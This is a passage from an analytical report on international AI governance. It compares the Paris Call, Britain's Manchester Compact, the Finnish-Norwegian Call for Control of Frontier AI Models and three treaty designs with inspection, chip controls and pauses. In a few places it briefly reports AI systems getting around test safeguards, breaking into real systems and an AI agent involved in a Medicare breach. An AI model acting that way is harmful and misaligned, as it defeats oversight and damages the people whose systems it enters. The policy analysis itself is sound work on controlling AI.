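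Signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This requires little of a company whose own government has not set or recognised any.

The third part of the declaration covers early warning. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", but they do not promise to share it. The phrase about precursor signals may be the most important in the declaration, because it could include a test result like the American laboratory's. The signatories will also explore "whether" a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Governments do commit to secure channels for whistleblowers.

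If the signatories carry out the declaration, it could provide part of an agreed method and some voluntary reporting. It creates no secretariat or right of access, and it does not set out what happens when a capability threshold is reached. Compared with the White House accord, which OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, it at least gives foreign governments a text they can quote to the companies.

### The Manchester Compact

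Britain has a more ambitious plan for the G20, which it chairs in 2027. On 22 September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. On 30 November he named the intended agreement the Manchester Compact. The Manchester summit is scheduled for 27–28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

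Burnham proposes four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public. The third guardrail could eventually give experts a right of access. In September Burnham spoke of standards to ensure "transparency and access", but the later list of guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* doesn't specify what the experts would be entitled to see. None of the guardrails sets a capability threshold.

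AISI is due to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. It had already set out its approach in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), writing that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It plans to develop good practice with AI companies, and that practice could later inform formal standards. It also noted that risks now arise while companies are still developing models. Standards for that stage would fill a gap left by laws that apply only once a model is released.

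| Promise | Who made it | By when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A common framework for evaluation and risk management | Paris Call signatories | No date |
| Standard-format results and a public repository | Paris Call signatories | No date |
| Mechanisms to shut down models, including internal ones | Developers that signed the Paris Call | No date |
| Interoperable security standards and more information sharing | Britain and Canada | No date |
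| Proposed technical standards, for discussion | AISI | Before the Miami summit in December 2026 |
| An attempt to agree the Manchester Compact | Britain | November 2027 |

Only the last two promises have dates, and neither was made by another country or a company. Burnham himself told MPs that waiting until November 2027 to agree on safeguards would be too late, according to Politico reporting cited in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Officials expect little of substance in Miami. A former British G20 negotiator said the first preparatory meetings, in December or January and again in March, usually settle what a summit will try to agree on.

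According to the same reporting, some people in the British government think the companies themselves would largely oversee the first set of standards, and a formal global agreement would come later, probably against resistance from the United States, China or both. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles needed a lot of work. Andrew Strait, a former senior official at AISI, thought full standards would take years to develop.

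The Carolina Principles, which G20 leaders are due to adopt in Miami just as Britain takes over the presidency, create another difficulty. Their advice against new regulators doesn't prevent an agreement on standards, and it may even suit the first stage of the British plan. But a compact that gave a new body the right to examine models would contradict what the same leaders had endorsed a year earlier. Some other body, perhaps the Network, would also have to keep the compact going after Britain's presidency ends.

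### Habits before duties

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology expert at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris Call, but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before."

A good deal of evidence supports him. After the Seoul summit in 2024, governments and companies were supposed to define red lines for AI at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. TVC News reports that the Paris summit instead moved away from that goal. Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, partly because it offered too little practical clarity on global governance. The thresholds that followed from Seoul are still set and judged by each company for itself.

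Supporters reply that governments need common formats and habits of reporting before they can impose duties. They are clearly right about mutual recognition, because Australia can't sensibly accept a British test result until the two countries agree on what it should contain. They are also partly right about incidents, because a 72-hour deadline is unfair if nobody knows which incidents count. The Paris repository and AISI's standards could settle such questions with little political difficulty.

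But a country doesn't need an international format before it requires developers to report incidents. California and the EU already require reports of some serious incidents, and officials can improve the forms as reports come in. A legal duty also produces reports from companies that would rather stay silent, which a voluntary scheme is most likely to miss. The case for starting with voluntary habits is therefore strongest for sharing and comparing results across borders, and it is a rather weak reason for Britain or Australia to delay its own law.

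## Proposals for an international agency or a treaty with limits

Some proposals would give a new international body some of the decisions about AI models, or set limits on AI development in a treaty. They go further than sharing test results and reporting incidents, which would leave all of those decisions to national governments.

### Four kinds of institution

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues sorted the possible international bodies into four models. The team came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, and included Yoshua Bengio.

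| Model | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on opportunities and risks | IPCC | Little research to draw on, political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, perhaps check compliance | ICAO, FATF, IAEA | Slow standards, persuading states to join, deciding which systems to cover |
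| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give countries access to it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Spreading dangerous capabilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers models and computing power for safety work | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models, taking researchers away from the companies |

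The UN's scientific panel now does much of what the Commission would do. Of the other three proposed bodies, only the Governance Organization could help control a dangerous model. Its monitoring could range from collecting governments' own reports to inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. They suggest that a small group of states with frontier developers might have to deal with urgent risks first, although this may make it harder to bring in other countries later.

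The Collaborative could make an agreement more attractive by giving governments that accept limits on AI access to its models. But a model worth offering as a reward may also be good at attacking networks. Ho and colleagues note that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes. Those may well be the states whose agreement matters most.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

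On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint appeal for stronger oversight. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
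2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

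The first list had 22 signatories, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland had two, its president and its prime minister. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Others could still sign the Call, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

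The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the launch (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Call in November, but the French safety group CeSIA says the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies. None of the three requests explicitly asks governments to pass a law making testing mandatory. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that the Call also does not suggest slowing AI development.

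Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency or global testing regime and specifies no thresholds. The Call's clause on an institution also leaves open who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold and how they would get the test result. The phrase "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into laboratories or just publishing a manual for national institutes.

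The Call also does not specify what the states could do after meeting. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews, but a body that can only convene governments would have less power than the IAEA's board. Still, few other texts signed by national leaders connect a capability threshold to any international response, even a meeting.

### Three designs

Researchers have drawn up more detailed plans. Belfield proposes combining an inspection agency with control of advanced chips and a joint project to build frontier AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty, under which development continues unless evaluators find an unacceptable risk. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted an agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence,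 meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks.

| | Belfield | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | The United States and its allies, probably without China | Must include the United States and China | Led by the United States and China, open to all |
| Trigger | Training above about 10^26 FLOP | Training above a threshold set by the institutes, then a finding of unacceptable risk | Training above 10^22 FLOP needs approval, and above 10^24 FLOP is banned |
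| Inspection | Remote monitoring, later spot checks in data centres | Audits of models by public institutes, plus inspections of data centres | Continuous monitoring of all but small groups of AI chips, plus inspections at 24 hours' notice |
| Penalty | No more advanced chips | A pause for the model, but nothing specified for a state that refuses | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
| Non-members | No advanced chips in large quantities | Not specified | No chips or chip-making equipment, and possible attack if they pursue superintelligence |

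### Belfield's agency, chip agreement and joint project

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would set standards for testing and security, check whether developers follow them and help spread the benefits of AI. It would monitor companies and data centres, whereas the organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed would certify countries. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of joint work by national institutes and the AI summits, and inspections to come last.

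The penalty comes from a separate Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would stop exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a state couldn't stay at the frontier by stockpiling them. Belfield cites an estimate that these chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips, so the restriction would affect few other buyers. A state that later complied could start buying again.

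Under the third part of the plan, the United States, its allies and leading companies would carry out the largest training runs together. One precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and receive technology and contracts in return. Belfield thought a run of 10^29 FLOP, 1,000 times California's threshold, might be possible by 2030 and would require hundreds of billions of dollars. He ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project came first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. But feasibility should count for more than the other qualities, because a project that never starts can't be safe or legitimate.

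The plan's biggest weakness is China's likely absence. Belfield expects China to be outside the agency because of general hostility between it and the United States, Chinese anger at export controls and fear of Chinese spying. The chip agreement might slow Chinese laboratories, but the agency's inspectors would have no right to enter them. Belfield replies that the United States already restricts chip exports to China, and that his agreement would at least offer a way to loosen the restrictions in return for verified assurances. To give those assurances, China would have to accept inspections designed by its rivals, which seems unlikely. The plan also depends on American leadership, and the present US government rejects international control of AI.

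### The conditional treaty

The conditional treaty would cover a model once its training exceeds a compute threshold, which AI safety institutes would set and revise. The institutes or other public bodies would then test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes concluded that the model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. The rules would ideally cover military models too.

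Scholefield and colleagues don't choose a number for the threshold. The thresholds in the earlier proposals they reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A chip running at an effective 4 × 10^14 operations per second would pass the lowest in about 29 days. Reaching the highest in 100 days would take about 2,900 such chips. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether the institutes oversee a few companies or many university departments.

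The treaty is also unclear about the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but a pause follows only if they determine that it does. They could be unable to reach either conclusion about many models, such as those that developers couldn't clear of biological risks in 2025. Those models would have been paused under the first standard but not the second. The first standard may be impossible to meet, since the paper itself quotes AISI's view that evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

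National politics could also affect the result. The paper cites research suggesting that institutes may get the deepest access only to models from their own countries, and would have to accept each other's findings. The American institute would then judge American models, and the American government would have to enforce a finding against its own companies. The treaty's provisions include no penalty for a government that refuses. They also leave out trade and shared benefits, which Scholefield and colleagues consider the most promising incentives for joining.

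These gaps are easier to fix than the absence of a member country, because a treaty conference could agree on a threshold and a standard of proof. The design's main advantage is that developers could keep building any model that passed the audits, so governments would give up much less than under a general halt.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues would permit training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to show them its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. Further training of existing models could not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

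Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals would be affected. The limit also follows from the training thresholds. On the draft's optimistic assumption of about 10^15 operations per second for each chip:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about 7 days

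10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 62.5 million seconds, or about 2 years

In a week, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could do work that requires approval without getting it, but reaching the banned level would take them two years.

That protection would weaken as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement, at which the computation needed for a given capability would fall a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. A capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would then need only 10^22, which 16 chips could perform in a week. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or its training much more efficient, along with funding or teaching such research. The paper calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but argues that the limits would not last without them.

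An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement and could act only by consensus. Any member could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting both powers gather their own intelligence and share everything the agreement's technical staff collect. Any member could also take "Protective Actions" against a state or group that it had credible evidence was trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes, but members would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first. The other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met the agreement's requirements.

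Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and allows rules against its abuse. That may be true for a small state with one secret data centre, but between the United States and China it would mean one nuclear power threatening to bomb the other over evidence that might be wrong. Few governments accept terms like the agreement's on anything they value. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender its large groups of chips, and it can still be attacked afterwards.

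### How far the nuclear analogy holds

The phrase "an IAEA for AI" became popular in 2023, when OpenAI's leaders and the UN secretary-general, among others, supported the idea. According to Belfield, critics mainly argue that states don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons, that AI is intangible software, and that the IAEA itself has failed. He replies that testing will produce evidence of the danger, that training requires enormous physical facilities, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable.

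His first reply is still fairly convincing. The Call's signatories cited recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and breaking into real systems. The other arguments depend on how closely AI resembles nuclear technology in four respects.

The analogy between nuclear weapons and frontier AI is stronger on supply than critics acknowledge. A bomb needs a scarce physical material, and frontier training needs scarce chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods he considers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The analogy breaks down after training. Every additional bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, but anyone who steals a model can copy it for almost nothing and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. The computation needed to train a model to a given capability also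 falls by two-thirds each year, with no comparable fall in the uranium needed for a bomb.

Nuclear inspectors also benefit from facilities that are hard to hide. The largest data centres are hard to hide too, but the comparison will probably become less accurate as dangerous training runs need fewer chips.

The line between civil and military use is much clearer for uranium than for AI. Most power reactors use fuel containing less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, which is why enrichment causes so many disputes, but inspectors can measure the percentage. No comparable measurement separates a model that finds software flaws for defenders from one that finds them for attackers. The proposals by Scholefield et al. and Scher et al. mostly avoid this problem by applying their limits to civil and military projects alike. That makes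 the limits easier to define but gives defence ministries a reason to oppose them.

The NPT offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Belfield would offer chips, and the Collaborative would offer models. A country can use medical isotopes without learning to build a bomb, but a copy of a frontier model includes its dangerous capabilities. Supervised use of a model that stays on someone else's computers would be safer, though a country that accepted it could lose access in a political dispute. The United States and China are a harder case. They would give up the most under a general limit, and nobody else has a comparable reward to offer them, so each would have to accept the other's restraint as its reward.

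The analogy is therefore most useful for monitoring chips and large training runs, which are physical, and is a poor guide to controlling a finished model.

### Objections and replies

Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the US government could already hold the leading developers responsible by enforcing EU law and existing laws against hacking. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

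Governments shouldn't wait for a treaty, and the EU and the United States have powers they have barely used. But existing law is weaker elsewhere. The agent in the Medicare breach reportedly broke no current Australian law. Hacking laws apply only after someone has broken into a system, so they don't help when a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability.

The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, responded to the Call with *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), which also urges governments to act at once, but with new laws. It calls on every country to license AI systems before development and release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt the most dangerous lines of development and exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. A country with a large market could use exclusion to learn about unreleased models, by requiring companies to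 give it access to them as a condition of selling there. A small country that tried this might lose the products.

Supporters of treaties also answer the complaint about delay by proposing to start with smaller steps. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs would follow. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles one of these steps. The early steps might not lead to the later ones, but they would be useful anyway.

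Concentration of power is a more troubling objection. Belfield's project would give one alliance control of the most advanced AI. The draft agreement would give two governments a veto over large-scale AI training everywhere and require them to keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because the first superintelligence might leave power with between one and ten people. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close and its owners could control it. Otherwise, the world would have accepted extensive surveillance to prevent something that wasn't about to happen. The conditional treaty carries less risk of concentrating power because it needs no central council or single project.

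A halt would also sacrifice future benefits, possibly for decades. The draft would let people keep using existing models and allow exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, but Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some valuable capabilities and the United States would lose its lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these losses. A government that believed the risk was that high would accept almost any economic loss to prevent superintelligence, so much of the dispute is over whether the risk is that high or negligible.

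Any of the three designs could also fail if a state hid chips, left the agreement or never joined. Proponents of the superintelligence agreement admit that covert projects might cause it to fail, and that leaders might one day have to weigh that danger against abandoning the agreement. Looser limits reduce the temptation to cheat, but they also let developers get closer to dangerous capabilities.

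### The undisclosed model under each design

The three designs and the Call would treat the American laboratory's undisclosed model, which its employees are already using, very differently.

The institution in the Call could convene states only if it learned of the result, and the Call does not require anyone to tell the institution.

Under Belfield's plan, the American regulator would probably learn of the danger. A company would have to give notice before a frontier training run, and independent experts would test the model after training and eventually during it too. But the regulator's main power over a finished model would be to refuse its release, and this model hasn't been released. The agency might learn of the danger by checking on the regulator's work, but China would be outside the agency and have no right to know.

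The conditional treaty fits the case best. Institutes would test the model during development, and if they found unacceptable risk, the US government would have to make sure the company paused before anyone was harmed. The treaty refers only to pausing a model's "development", so its drafters would need to add that a pause also stops employees from using the model.

The draft agreement on superintelligence is the strictest of the three, but its effect depends on when it takes force. If it had been in force before training began, the company could not have legally trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 120 times the limit. If the company had finished the model first, the agreement would cap further training but generally let existing models keep running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft concentrates on training, and that governments must also control the use of models once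 they can cause a catastrophe just by running.
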